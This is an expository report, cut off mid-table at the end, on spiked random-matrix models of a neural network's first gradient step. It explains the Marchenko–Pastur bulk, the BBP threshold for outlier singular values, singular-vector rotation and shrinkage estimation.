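# Spiked random-matrix models of a neural network's training step: how a gradient update creates outlier directions in the weights

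## What does an untrained weight matrix look like, and what does a gradient step add to it?

A spiked random-matrix model describes a large matrix as random noise in every entry plus a signal made of one or a few fixed directions. Statisticians and signal-processing engineers use such models to work out when a weak pattern in noisy measurements becomes visible. Deep learning theorists apply them to neural networks, whose weight matrices start out random and change a little at a time during training. If we treat the starting weights as the noise and the first change as the signal, the theorems about spiked matrices describe how that change affects the weights.

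The standard test case is a two-layer network. An input x is a list of d numbers. The first layer computes h = Wx, where the weight matrix W has d columns and N rows, one for each neuron. A fixed nonlinear function σ, such as tanh, then acts on each entry of h, and a second list of weights, a, combines the results into the output f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx). Larger networks apply many such matrices in sequence.

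Before training, each entry of W is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance 1/d. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022), which first worked out the effect of one training step in this model, uses the same initialisation but writes W with neurons as columns rather than rows. The variance is 1/d so that the size of a neuron's result doesn't depend on d. If the d numbers in x each have size about 1, the neuron adds up d random terms of variance about 1/d, and its result also has size about 1.

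### Singular values and two ways to measure a matrix

Looking at the entries of W₀, the matrix before training, is not very informative, since they are just a million or so independent random numbers. The singular value decomposition is a better way in. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

W is a sum of at most min(N, d) pieces of the form s uvᵀ. Each v is a direction in the space of inputs and each u a direction in the space of outputs. All have length 1, the v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The outer product uvᵀ is an N × d table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. It has rank one, meaning that its output is a multiple of u for every input. The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, and the full list is the spectrum. W maps the input v₁ to s₁u₁, which is u₁ stretched by s₁. It turns the sphere of inputs of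 length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes.

The operator norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is its largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix, which has only one nonzero singular value, but they are far apart for a random matrix. W₀ has Nd entries of variance 1/d, so its Frobenius norm is about √N. Its operator norm, as Ba and colleagues note, stays at a constant size as the network grows. The Frobenius norm is large only because hundreds or thousands of directions contribute to it.

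### The spectrum of pure noise

The singular values of W₀ are much more orderly than its entries. Let N and d grow with their ratio γ = N/d fixed, and a histogram of the singular values settles onto a definite curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Textbooks usually state it for the squares of the singular values. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, give it for the singular values themselves when γ is at most 1, and a small change to the denominator extends it to every γ:

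ρ(s) = √(4γ − (s² − 1 − γ)²) / (π · min(γ, 1) · s)

This density is nonzero only between the edges |1 − √γ| and 1 + √γ. The band between them is called the bulk, and its upper end is the bulk edge. For example, a layer with 20,000 neurons and 14,000 inputs has γ ≈ 1.43, so its bulk runs from about 0.20 to 2.20.

For a square matrix, the formula simplifies to √(4 − s²)/π, a quarter circle (up to vertical scale) between 0 and 2. Near the upper edge, the density falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the edge, so few singular values lie there. Out of 1000 singular values, about 13 lie above 1.9, and on average fewer than one lies above 1.99.

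The curve alone does not rule out a stray singular value far above the edge, because one value in a thousand barely shows in a histogram. If pure noise could produce such strays, an isolated singular value after training would not be evidence that training had an effect. A separate theorem, the Bai–Yin law, rules them out for large matrices by showing that the largest singular value converges to the edge. As stated in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the law requires only independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, so weights from a uniform distribution have the same edge as Gaussian weights of equal variance.

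The same text gives a bound for Gaussian matrices of finite size. In this section's scaling, the largest singular value exceeds 1 + √γ + t/√d with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2). For a 1000 by 1000 matrix, the chance of a singular value above 2.2 is therefore less than one in a hundred million.

Many networks start with a larger weight variance, g/d instead of 1/d. This only scales the singular values by √g, so the edge moves to √g(1 + √γ) (*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution*, 2026). With g = 2, a common choice for networks that use the ReLU nonlinearity max(0, h), the edge for a square layer is about 2.83.

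Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, trained small networks from Gaussian weights and compared their singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur curve during training. At the start, the values matched the curve almost exactly, as the theory predicts, and none lay beyond its edge. After 200 batches, the curve had begun to underpredict how many values lay near the edge, and after 400, a persistent shoulder of large values had formed outside it. The bulk had also shifted to the right, so 400 batches had a more complicated effect than a single step and did more than add a few isolated values to an unchanged bulk.

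### What one gradient step adds

Training reduces a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient of L with respect to W is an N × d matrix of slopes, one for each weight. A step of gradient descent multiplies this matrix by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from W.

The slopes have a lot of structure. A weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss in only one way: it multiplies the input number xⱼ and adds the product to hᵢ. By the chain rule its slope is

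∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂hᵢ) · xⱼ = gᵢxⱼ.

So for a single training example the whole gradient is the outer product gxᵀ. The vector x is the forward signal, the numbers that came into the layer. The vector g is the backward signal, which records how sensitive the loss is to each neuron's result. In the two-layer network gᵢ = L′ · aᵢ · σ′(hᵢ), where L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The same form holds at any layer of a deeper network, with the outputs of the layer below in place of x, as Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, show. With n training examples the gradient is the average of n such products, and the weights after one step are

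W₁ = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = −(η/n) · (g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ).

The update ΔW is a sum of n outer products for any data and any learning rate, so its rank can be as high as n or the matrix's smaller dimension, whichever is less. But for the first step from random weights, ΔW is close to a single outer product, which is why the spiked model fits. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, therefore treat W₁ as W₀ plus one rank-one term and a remainder whose operator norm vanishes in the limit of large networks.

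In the proportional limit, the width N, the input dimension d and the number of examples n go to infinity together at fixed ratios. Moniri and Hassani place this limit between two better-known extremes. When N is far larger than d and n, the theory becomes tractable, but the features often stay at their random starting values. When N is far smaller than d, the features do change, but few modern networks are that narrow.

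The ratio γ must also stay fixed for the noise spectrum to keep a definite shape against which to compare an update. If d grew faster than N, both edges would converge to 1 and the bulk would shrink to a point. If N grew faster than d, the bulk would stay about 2 wide, but its centre would go to infinity. Fixing n/d keeps the number of examples comparable to the number of inputs, so the average over examples remains a noisy estimate of its target direction.

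In this report, a spike is a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ added to the noise, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the spike's strength. An outlier is a singular value of the sum that lies outside the bulk. A spike can cause an outlier, but a weak spike can also leave none. Capitaine and Donati-Martin (2016) make the same distinction for eigenvalues in their survey, *Spectrum of deformed random matrices and free probability*. Papers on neural networks often don't, and Ba and colleagues use "spike" for both.

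### A 1000 by 1000 example

When N = d = 1000, the entries of W₀ have a typical size of 1/√1000, or 0.032, and its largest singular value is about 2. Suppose an update adds ΔW = 3uvᵀ, where every entry of u and v is ±1/√1000 and the signs are independent of W₀. This changes each weight by 0.003, about a tenth of a typical weight.

| | W₀ | ΔW | W₀ + ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 0.0316 | 0.0030 | 0.0318 |
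| Frobenius norm | 31.6 | 3.0 | 31.8 |
| Operator norm | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

By the first two measures almost nothing has happened. By the third, the update is bigger than the entire random matrix.

ΔW has smaller entries than W₀ but a larger effect on the input v, because most of W₀'s contribution cancels. When v is the input, one neuron in ΔW adds up 1000 terms of size 0.0001, all with the same sign, and gets about 0.095. The same neuron in W₀ adds up 1000 terms that are ten times as large but have random signs, and gets about 0.032. Over all the neurons, W₀ produces an output of length 1 and ΔW an output of length 3. An input in a random direction has only a small component along v, so ΔW contributes a length of only about 0.1. The update therefore has little effect on nearly all inputs and dominates only for the few with a large component along v.

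The mismatch grows with width. Yang and colleagues compare an n × n weight matrix with an update whose operator norm is of the same order, and find that the update's entries are smaller by a factor of √n. They point out that whether a wide network's weights hardly move during training, as is commonly claimed, depends on how one measures the change.

In this example, the update is just barely detectable from the individual weights. It raises their standard deviation by 0.45 per cent, which is enough to notice with a million entries if one knows the starting variance exactly, but one would learn nothing about u or v from it. The change is easy to see in a plot of the singular values, where nearly all of them lie between 0 and 2 and one lies alone at about 3.3. The rest of the plot barely changes because, by an inequality that Capitaine and Donati-Martin cite, adding a rank-one matrix to a 1000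 by 1000 matrix changes the share of singular values below any given level by at most one in a thousand.

Simple arguments bound the value of 3.3 from above and below. The operator norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the largest singular value cannot exceed 5. It also cannot fall much below 3, because uᵀ(W₀ + ΔW)v equals 3 plus a random term of size about 0.03. There must therefore be an outlier between roughly 3 and 5. For an update of strength 1.5, the same arguments give a range of about 1.5 to 3.5. This range includes the bulk edge at 2, so the bounds are too loose to determine whether there is an outlier.

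So a theory of the training step has to predict whether an outlier appears for a given strength θ and shape γ, its singular value, and the directions of its singular vectors, which the noise tilts away from u and v. In a real step, v is itself only an estimate, from n examples, of a direction in the function that generated the labels. Unlike the signs in the example, a real update also depends on the random matrix it is added to, because the backward signal contains σ′(h) and h = W₀x. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, point out that standard spiked models typically assume no such dependence.

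## How strong must an added direction be to stand out, and how much is it inflated?

For a square Gaussian weight matrix, a spike of strength θ produces an outlier when θ exceeds 1, and the outlier's singular value is θ + 1/θ. In the 1000 by 1000 example, the update of strength 3 gives an outlier at 3.33. The update of strength 1.5, for which the simple bounds were inconclusive, gives one at 2.17, a little above the bulk edge at 2. The threshold and the formula are special cases of a theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi that covers many other kinds of noise matrix.

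The theorem is about a noise matrix plus r spikes,

W = W₀ + θ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + θᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

in the limit where N and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio γ. The histogram of W₀'s singular values must settle onto a fixed curve with an upper edge b, and the largest singular value must converge to b, so that the noise produces no outliers of its own. Gaussian weights meet both conditions, by the Marchenko–Pastur and Bai–Yin laws. The number of spikes and their strengths must stay fixed as the matrix grows. Finally, the spikes must point in directions unrelated to W₀. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi ensure this by drawing the entries of the u's and v's at random, independently of the noise. If W₀ is Gaussian, rotating it does not change its distribution, so any fixed directions will do.

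The answer depends on the noise only through one function, the D-transform. For N ≤ d and any z above b, let φ(z) be the average of z/(z² − s²) over the singular values s of W₀. Then

D(z) = φ(z) · [γφ(z) + (1 − γ)/z].

As z increases from the edge b, D(z) falls from its limiting value D(b) towards zero. A spike of strength θ produces an outlier if 1/θ² is less than D(b), and the outlier lies at the z that solves D(z) = 1/θ². Otherwise, the equation has no solution above the edge, and the corresponding singular value converges to b. The BBP transition occurs at the threshold θ = 1/√D(b).

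### From a million entries to a two by two determinant

The proof is short enough to follow in full for one spike. Let z be a singular value of W = W₀ + θuvᵀ that is not also a singular value of W₀, and let û and v̂ be its output and input directions. By definition Wv̂ = zû and Wᵀû = zv̂, or

W₀v̂ + αu = zû
W₀ᵀû + βv = zv̂

with α = θ(vᵀv̂) and β = θ(uᵀû). These are N + d equations, but the spike enters them only through the two numbers α and β. Multiplying the first line by z and using the second to replace zv̂ gives

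(z² − W₀W₀ᵀ)û = zαu + βW₀v.

The matrix on the left has an inverse because z is not a singular value of W₀. Apply the inverse and take the inner product of both sides with u. The left side becomes β/θ. Doing the same for v̂ gives a second equation, and the pair reads

Aα + (C − 1/θ)β = 0
(C − 1/θ)α + Bβ = 0

where

A = uᵀ z(z² − W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹ u
B = vᵀ z(z² − W₀ᵀW₀)⁻¹ v
C = uᵀ (z² − W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹ W₀v.

If α and β were both zero, z would be a singular value of W₀ after all. So the pair has a nonzero solution, and its determinant must vanish:

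AB − (1/θ − C)² = 0.

Every step so far is exact and deterministic. With r spikes, A, B and C become r by r blocks, and the determinant is that of a 2r by 2r matrix, however large the weight matrix is. *The outliers among the singular values of large rectangular random matrices* (Chapon, Couillet and colleagues, 2012) starts from the same reduction for Gaussian noise whose variance differs from column to column.

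We use randomness to evaluate A, B and C. Let sᵢ be the singular values of W₀, with output directions pᵢ and input directions qᵢ. A is the sum of (uᵀpᵢ)² · z/(z² − sᵢ²) over all N output directions. Since u has length 1 and no special relation to the pᵢ, each squared inner product is 1/N on average, and the sum converges to φ(z). B is a similar sum over the d input directions. N of these have the singular values sᵢ and the other d − N have singular value zero, so B converges to γφ(z) + (1 − γ)/z. The terms of C contain (uᵀpᵢ)(vᵀqᵢ), which is negative as often as positive, so C shrinks to a size of about 1/√d. In the limit, the determinant condition therefore becomes AB = 1/θ², or D(z) = 1/θ².

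With several spikes, the entries that link one spike to another vanish for the same reason C does. The determinant then splits into one equation per spike, so the spikes don't affect one another. All of this assumes the spikes are independent of W₀. For spikes coupled to W₀, Lauditi and colleagues need a determinant twice as large.

Adding r rank-one matrices to W₀ can push at most r singular values above the edge. The k-th largest singular value of the resulting matrix W cannot exceed the (k − r)-th largest of W₀, so the (r + 1)-th largest of W is no larger than the top singular value of W₀.

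### Gaussian weights

For a square Gaussian matrix, averaging z/(z² − s²) over the quarter circle gives

φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2.

This function satisfies φ + 1/φ = z. With γ = 1, the D-transform is φ², so the condition D = 1/θ² becomes φ = 1/θ. Substituting this into the first equation gives z = θ + 1/θ. The maximum of φ is 1, reached at the edge, so a solution exists only if θ is greater than 1.

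For a general shape, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi find D(b) = 1/√γ, which puts the threshold at γ^(1/4). The largest singular value of W converges to

√((1 + θ²)(γ + θ²)) / θ if θ > γ^(1/4), and to 1 + √γ otherwise.

The same formula holds for a layer with more neurons than inputs, because the theorem can be applied to the transpose. Because of the fourth root, the threshold depends only weakly on the layer's shape. It is 1.09 for the layer with 20,000 neurons and 14,000 inputs, and it reaches 2 only when there are sixteen times as many neurons as inputs.

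The table gives the largest singular value for three shapes. Their thresholds are 0.71, 1 and 1.41, and their bulk edges are 1.5, 2 and 3.

| Spike strength θ | N = d/4 | N = d | Inflation for N = d | N = 4d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 2 (no outlier) | – | 3 (no outlier) |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 2.03 | 0.83 | 3 (no outlier) |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 4.61 |

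A spike can stand out even when it is weaker than the noise's largest singular value. In the square case, the noise's singular values reach 2, but a spike stands out once its strength exceeds 1. At that threshold, the spike accounts for about 1/N of the sum of squared entries in an N by N matrix, or 0.1 per cent when N is 1000.

Larger initial weights raise the strength a spike needs to stand out. If the initial variance is g/d, the threshold becomes √g · γ^(1/4). For a square matrix, a spike of strength θ above this threshold produces an outlier at θ + g/θ. In a square ReLU layer with g = 2, the threshold is √2 ≈ 1.41, so an update of strength 1.2 would leave no outlier.

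In a training step, θ is the learning rate times the operator norm of the gradient, so the threshold amounts to a minimum learning rate. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) works this out for a linear network trained on labels from a target function, called the teacher. As the learning rate or the gradient grows, an isolated singular value aligned with the training signal emerges from the bulk. The fixed-r theorem does not cover updates whose rank grows with the network, for which the paper points to a separate theory.

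### Why the inflation fades

The outlier always lies above θ because noise adds to the output along the spike's own directions. Applying W to the input v gives θu + W₀v, where W₀v is a random vector of length about √γ, nearly perpendicular to u. By the Pythagorean theorem, the output has length about √(θ² + γ). Similarly, Wᵀu = θv + W₀ᵀu has length about √(θ² + 1). The outlier equals the product of these two lengths divided by θ.

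The noise has a fixed size, but it inflates the outlier less as the strength θ of the added direction grows. For large θ, √(θ² + γ) is about θ + γ/(2θ) and √(θ² + 1) is about θ + 1/(2θ), so the inflation is roughly (1 + γ)/(2θ). For square matrices it is exactly 1/θ, which is 83 per cent of the threshold strength at θ = 1.2, where the spike is only just visible, and 25 per cent at θ = 4.

Just above the threshold, the outlier hardly moves as the spike strength θ grows. Its rate of change with θ is 1 − 1/θ² in the square case, which is zero at θ = 1. Raising θ from 1 to 1.2 lifts the top singular value by 0.03, while raising it from 4 to 4.2 lifts it by 0.19. Estimating an update's strength from a plot of singular values requires undoing this distortion. An outlier at s in a square Gaussian matrix comes from a spike of strength (s + √(s² − 4))/2, so an outlier at 2.5 comes from a spike of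 strength 2, and one at 2.03 from a spike of strength about 1.2. *High dimensional deformed rectangular matrices with applications in matrix denoising* (Ding, 2017) uses this kind of inversion to estimate the strength of a signal from noisy data.

### Orthogonal matrices have no threshold

The threshold exists because the Marchenko–Pastur density falls to zero at the edge b. As z approaches b, singular values very close to b contribute very large terms z/(z² − s²) to φ. When there are few enough of them, the average stays finite, and the equation for a weak spike, whose 1/θ² is large, has no solution. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that if the density behaves like (b − s)^a near the edge, the threshold is above zero if and only if a is positive. For the Marchenko–Pastur law, a is 1/2. If the density kept a constant height right up to b, every spike would produce an outlier, however weak.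 *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) had earlier established the same criterion for eigenvalues of symmetric matrices.

A random orthogonal matrix is an extreme case, because all its singular values equal 1. For a square one, φ(z) = z/(z² − 1), which is infinite at the edge. Setting φ = 1/θ gives z² − θz − 1 = 0, so the outlier is at

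(θ + √(θ² + 4)) / 2.

A spike of strength 0.1 moves the top singular value from 1 to 1.05. A spike of strength 0.9, which produces no outlier above a Gaussian spectrum, moves it to 1.55. The starting matrix matters little for strong spikes. A spike of strength 4 gives a top singular value of 4.24, compared with 4.25 for Gaussian weights.

This result can also be derived without random-matrix theory. Since W₀ is orthogonal, W₀ + θuvᵀ = W₀(I + θqvᵀ) with q = W₀ᵀu. The factor W₀ only rotates or reflects, so it doesn't change the singular values. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and if q and v are perpendicular, I + θqvᵀ is a shear, which slides each point along q in proportion to its component along v. A shear of any strength stretches one direction and compresses another, which produces one outlier above 1 and another below 1, at (−θ + √(θ² + 4))/2.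 Their product is 1 because a shear preserves area. The other N − 2 singular values stay at 1.

Some networks start from orthogonal matrices. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes the usual way to make one, which is to draw a Gaussian matrix, take the orthogonal factor of its QR decomposition, and keep only some of the rows if the layer is rectangular. The singular values of such a layer all equal 1, so even a very weak rank-one update produces an isolated singular value. A real first update also has a small remainder beyond its rank-one part, which should spread the values at 1 into a narrow band, so the spike would have to be stronger than the remainder to stand out.

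The update adds θu(vᵀx) to the layer's output whether the starting matrix is orthogonal or Gaussian, and only its visibility in the spectrum differs. So the missing threshold for orthogonal matrices doesn't show that an orthogonal layer learns more from the same step, or that orthogonal starting weights improve performance. According to *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026), earlier theory had not managed to show such an improvement over Gaussian weights for nonlinear networks of finite width.

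### The threshold in covariance matrices

The threshold first came up in statistics, in the study of sample covariance matrices. Suppose we measure p independent quantities, each with variance 1, on each of n samples. The true covariance matrix is then the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. But when p is comparable to n, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix estimated from the data spread over a wide band, given by the Marchenko–Pastur law in its squared form. Real data often had a few eigenvalues well above this band, as in a set of 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each measured at 256 points. To explain such cases, Iain Johnstone proposed the spiked population model in 2001, in which all the true eigenvalues are 1 except for a few larger ones. The question was how large a true eigenvalue ℓ must be to produce an estimated eigenvalue above the band.

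Johnstone's model can be written as an additive model. If the true covariance has one eigenvalue ℓ and the rest equal 1, each sample is noise of variance 1 plus a random multiple of a fixed direction, where the multiple has variance ℓ − 1. Placing the n samples side by side and dividing by √n gives a p by n Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/n, plus a spike whose strength converges to √(ℓ − 1). With γ = p/n, the condition θ > γ^(1/4) becomes ℓ > 1 + √γ.

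In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found this critical value for complex Gaussian data and worked out how the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on either side of it. They wrote that the value came out of a detail of the computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. The later determinant argument provides one, since the critical strength is where 1/θ² equals the largest value that D can take outside the bulk.

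Most data are real rather than complex, and Baik and colleagues could only conjecture that the threshold was the same for real data. Their method used an integral over the group of unitary matrices, which has no straightforward analogue for real matrices (Bloemendal and Virág, 2010, *Limits of spiked random matrices I*). Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved where the outliers lie using a different method. Their theorem holds for real and complex data, every ratio p/n, and any distribution of entries with a finite fourth moment. Debashis Paul independently proved part of the result for real Gaussian data.

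Baik and Silverstein also checked the limit on simulated data with 1000 quantities, 2000 samples and true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The theory predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data made only of the values +1 and −1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 100 quantities and 200 samples, the Gaussian outliers were 3.55 and 4.66. These are single runs, but they suggest that the limit is a usable approximation even for matrices with a hundred rows.

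Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi extended the theory beyond the Marchenko–Pastur law, which the covariance results rely on. The D-transform works for any limiting noise spectrum, so it also covers the orthogonal case.

### Fluctuations in matrices of finite size

For a finite matrix, the outlier scatters around its limit. Chapon and colleagues show that in complex Gaussian noise the scatter is itself Gaussian and of order 1/√N. Adapted to real entries, which double the variance, their formula gives an outlier in a square matrix a standard deviation of

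√((1 − 1/θ²)/N).

For N = 1000 and θ = 3, the standard deviation is 0.030, so the outlier in the earlier example should fall at 3.33 ± 0.03. For a very strong spike, the standard deviation approaches 1/√N, the size of the random term uᵀW₀v.

Below the threshold, the largest singular value behaves as if there were no spike. It follows the Tracy–Widom law, the universal distribution for the largest value of a random matrix. Its fluctuations are of order N^(−2/3), smaller than those of an outlier. For a 1000 by 1000 Gaussian matrix, the largest singular value is typically 1.99 ± 0.01.

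The two regimes meet in a narrow window around the threshold. A spike of strength 1 + ε puts the outlier only about ε² above the edge. The edge fluctuates by N^(−2/3), so the spike is lost in these fluctuations until ε is about N^(−1/3). Ding proves that the transition happens on this scale for rectangular matrices. The window is about 0.1 wide at N = 1000 and about 0.05 at N = 10,000. So in a layer of ordinary size, the theorem's sharp threshold becomes a gradual change, and an update of strength 1.05 could not be reliably distinguished from no update in one plot of singular values. The spike of strength 1.2 in the table, with a predicted outlier at 2.03 ± 0.02, would usually stand out at N = 1000, but not by much. Inside the window, Baik and colleagues found a family of distributions for complex data that interpolates between the two regimes, and Bloemendal and Virág proved the corresponding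 result for real data.

Many networks start from uniform rather than Gaussian weights, but this does not change the outlier's position. Ding proves that the same threshold and formula hold for independent, identically distributed noise whose moments are all finite, with spikes in any fixed directions. He also simulated sparse spikes of strength 2 in Gaussian matrices of sizes from 200 to 2000, with 1000 repetitions per size, and the errors shrank at the predicted rate.

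The shape of the fluctuations is less robust. Chapon and colleagues give the example of a spike that sits in a single entry of the matrix. The outlier then depends directly on the random weight in that entry, and if the weight isn't Gaussian, neither are the fluctuations. *Singular vector and singular subspace distribution for the matrix denoising model* (Bao, Ding and Wang, 2018) proves that the overlap between the observed and true directions has Gaussian fluctuations if the noise is Gaussian or if at least one of u and v is spread over many entries. Chapon and colleagues conjecture that the singular value also has Gaussian fluctuations when the spike is spread out. If so, the choice between uniform and Gaussian starting weights should make little difference for an update that involves many neurons and many inputs.

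## How far do the singular vectors rotate, and what can be recovered?

In a square Gaussian matrix, an outlier's singular vectors have an overlap of 1 − 1/θ² with the directions of the spike that caused it. At θ = 2 the overlap is 0.75, which is an angle of 30 degrees. For other shapes, the output and input directions rotate by different amounts. Let û and v̂ be the observed directions. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that, above the threshold γ^(1/4), the overlaps converge to

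(uᵀû)² → 1 − γ(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + γ))
(vᵀv̂)² → 1 − (γ + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))

Below the threshold, both converge to zero. For a square matrix the two formulas agree:

| Spike strength θ | Top singular value | Overlap, either side | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (no outlier) | 0 | 90° |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 56° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 30° |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 14° |

A spike of strength 1.2 is visible as an outlier, but the outlier's singular vectors have larger components perpendicular to the spike's vectors than along them. In their earlier work on symmetric matrices, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi picture the observed vector as lying on a cone around the true one. The theory determines the cone's angle, but the vector's position on the cone is random. With Gaussian noise and θ = 2, û is about 0.87u plus 0.5 times a random unit vector perpendicular to u.

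### Where the formulas come from

The determinant calculation for the outlier's position already contains half of the answer. It led to two linear equations in α = θ(vᵀv̂) and β = θ(uᵀû). In the limit they become

φα − β/θ = 0
−α/θ + φ̃β = 0

where φ̃(z) = γφ(z) + (1 − γ)/z. At the outlier's position, this two by two system is singular. Its solutions (the kernel of the matrix of coefficients) form a line, β = θφα. The kernel therefore fixes the ratio of the two cosines, uᵀû = θφ(z) · vᵀv̂, but not their sizes.

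To find the sizes, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use the fact that û has length 1. There is also a shortcut. If we change θ slightly, the outlier z moves at the rate ûᵀ(uvᵀ)v̂, so

(uᵀû)(vᵀv̂) = dz/dθ.

In the square case, φ = 1/θ at the outlier, so the two cosines are equal. Each overlap is then 1 − 1/θ², the derivative of the outlier's position θ + 1/θ. An outlier just above the threshold therefore hardly moves when θ grows, because its singular vectors have almost no component along the spike.

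The same shortcut works for orthogonal starting weights, where the outlier is at (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2. Its derivative, and so the overlap, is ½(1 + θ/√(θ² + 4)), which never falls below one half. Even a spike of strength 0.1 has an overlap of 0.52. A weak shear stretches most strongly along the line halfway between its two directions, at 45 degrees to each, which corresponds to an overlap of one half.

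### The smaller side rotates less

In a layer with a quarter as many neurons as inputs (γ = 1/4), a spike of strength 1 produces an outlier at 1.58, just outside the edge at 1.5. The overlap is 0.6 for the output direction but only 0.375 for the input direction.

The difference is easier to understand if we factor the formulas:

(uᵀû)² → θ²/(θ² + γ) · (1 − γ/θ⁴)
(vᵀv̂)² → θ²/(θ² + 1) · (1 − γ/θ⁴)

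The first factor is the overlap we would get if we knew the direction on the other side exactly. As in the earlier Pythagorean argument, W₀ adds noise to the spike. This noise has length √γ = 0.5 on the output side and 1 on the input side, because the output space has fewer dimensions. The first factor is therefore 0.8 on the output side and 0.5 on the input side. The second factor, 0.75 on both sides, is the further reduction in overlap because we know neither direction, and it falls to zero at the threshold.

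With four times as many neurons as inputs and θ = 2, the two overlaps swap, so the input direction has the overlap of 0.6. The input direction, which determines which inputs the update acts on, is therefore easier to read from the spectrum of a layer with many neurons than from one with few.

### How much of an outlier is signal

The rotation also explains the inflation. An outlier's singular value is ûᵀWv̂, and W is the sum of W₀ and the spike, so it splits into two parts:

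s = θ(uᵀû)(vᵀv̂) + ûᵀW₀v̂

For a square matrix, the signal part of the outlier singular value is θ − 1/θ and the noise part is 2/θ. At θ = 2 these are 1.5 and 1.0, which add up to the observed 2.5. Along the true directions u and v, the noise adds almost nothing, so uᵀWv stays near 2. The outlier is larger because the top singular vectors û and v̂ are the unit vectors that maximize ûᵀWv̂, and rotating away from u and v increases the noise part by more than it reduces the signal part.

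Suppose the spike is strong, and we tilt û from u towards W₀v and v̂ from v towards W₀ᵀu, both by a small angle δ. The signal falls by about θδ², while the noise part grows by about 2δ. The best tilt is δ = 1/θ, which lowers the signal by 1/θ and raises the noise part by 2/θ, for a net inflation of 1/θ. The small-angle argument is approximate, but these amounts are exact in the large-matrix limit for every θ above 1.

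Close to the threshold, an outlier singular value comes mostly from noise. At θ = 1.2, the added direction contributes 0.37 of the total 2.03, and at θ = 4 it contributes 3.75 of 4.25. In the rectangular example with γ = 1/4, it contributes 0.47 of 1.58. An isolated singular value is good evidence that something other than noise is present, but it can be much larger than the added direction's contribution.

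### Several spikes

When spikes have different strengths, each outlier's singular vectors align with their own spike, and their overlaps with the other spikes vanish. *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (Gavish and Donoho, 2014) plots a 100 by 100 example with spikes of strength 2.5 and 1.7. The theoretical outlier values are 2.90 and 2.29, and the overlaps with their own spikes are 0.84 and 0.65.

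When two spikes have equal strength, the matrix doesn't determine their individual directions, even without noise. This is because rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ in the same way, leaves θ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) unchanged. With noise, the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives only the squared length of û's projection onto the plane of u₁ and u₂, which is 0.75 for a square matrix with θ = 2. The squared overlap with u₁ alone could be anything from 0 to 0.75. If û leans towards u₁ within its plane, though, v̂ still leans equally towards v₁.

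In a finite matrix, nearly equal strengths cause the same problem. The noise perturbs the spikes by about 1/√N, so when two strengths differ by less than this, the singular vectors mix the two spikes' directions. At N = 1000 this is about 0.03, so for spikes of strength 2.00 and 2.01 we could estimate the plane they span, but not their separate directions.

### Estimating the spike from the matrix alone

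Someone who sees only W can estimate a spike's strength by inverting the inflation formula, as shown earlier for square matrices. For any shape, an outlier at s gives

θ² = ½ · [s² − γ − 1 + √((s² − γ − 1)² − 4γ)].

The overlap formulas then give the angles by which û and v̂ have rotated. The angles alone are not enough to undo the rotation, because each true vector could lie anywhere on a cone around its estimate. The best available estimate of the spike therefore has the form ηûv̂ᵀ, with only the size η left to choose.

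The obvious choices are to leave η at s or to correct it to θ. Gavish and Donoho show that neither minimises the squared Frobenius error, the sum of squared errors over all entries. For one spike this error is

θ² + η² − 2θη(uᵀû)(vᵀv̂),

which is smallest at η = θ(uᵀû)(vᵀv̂), exactly the signal part of the outlier. In the square case this equals √(s² − 4). Since the directions are wrong, a full-sized estimate would put too much weight on the wrong entries, and it pays to shrink below the true strength. For a spike of strength 2 in a square matrix, the options compare as follows:

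| Treatment of the outlier at 2.5 | Size η | Squared Frobenius error |
|---|---|---|
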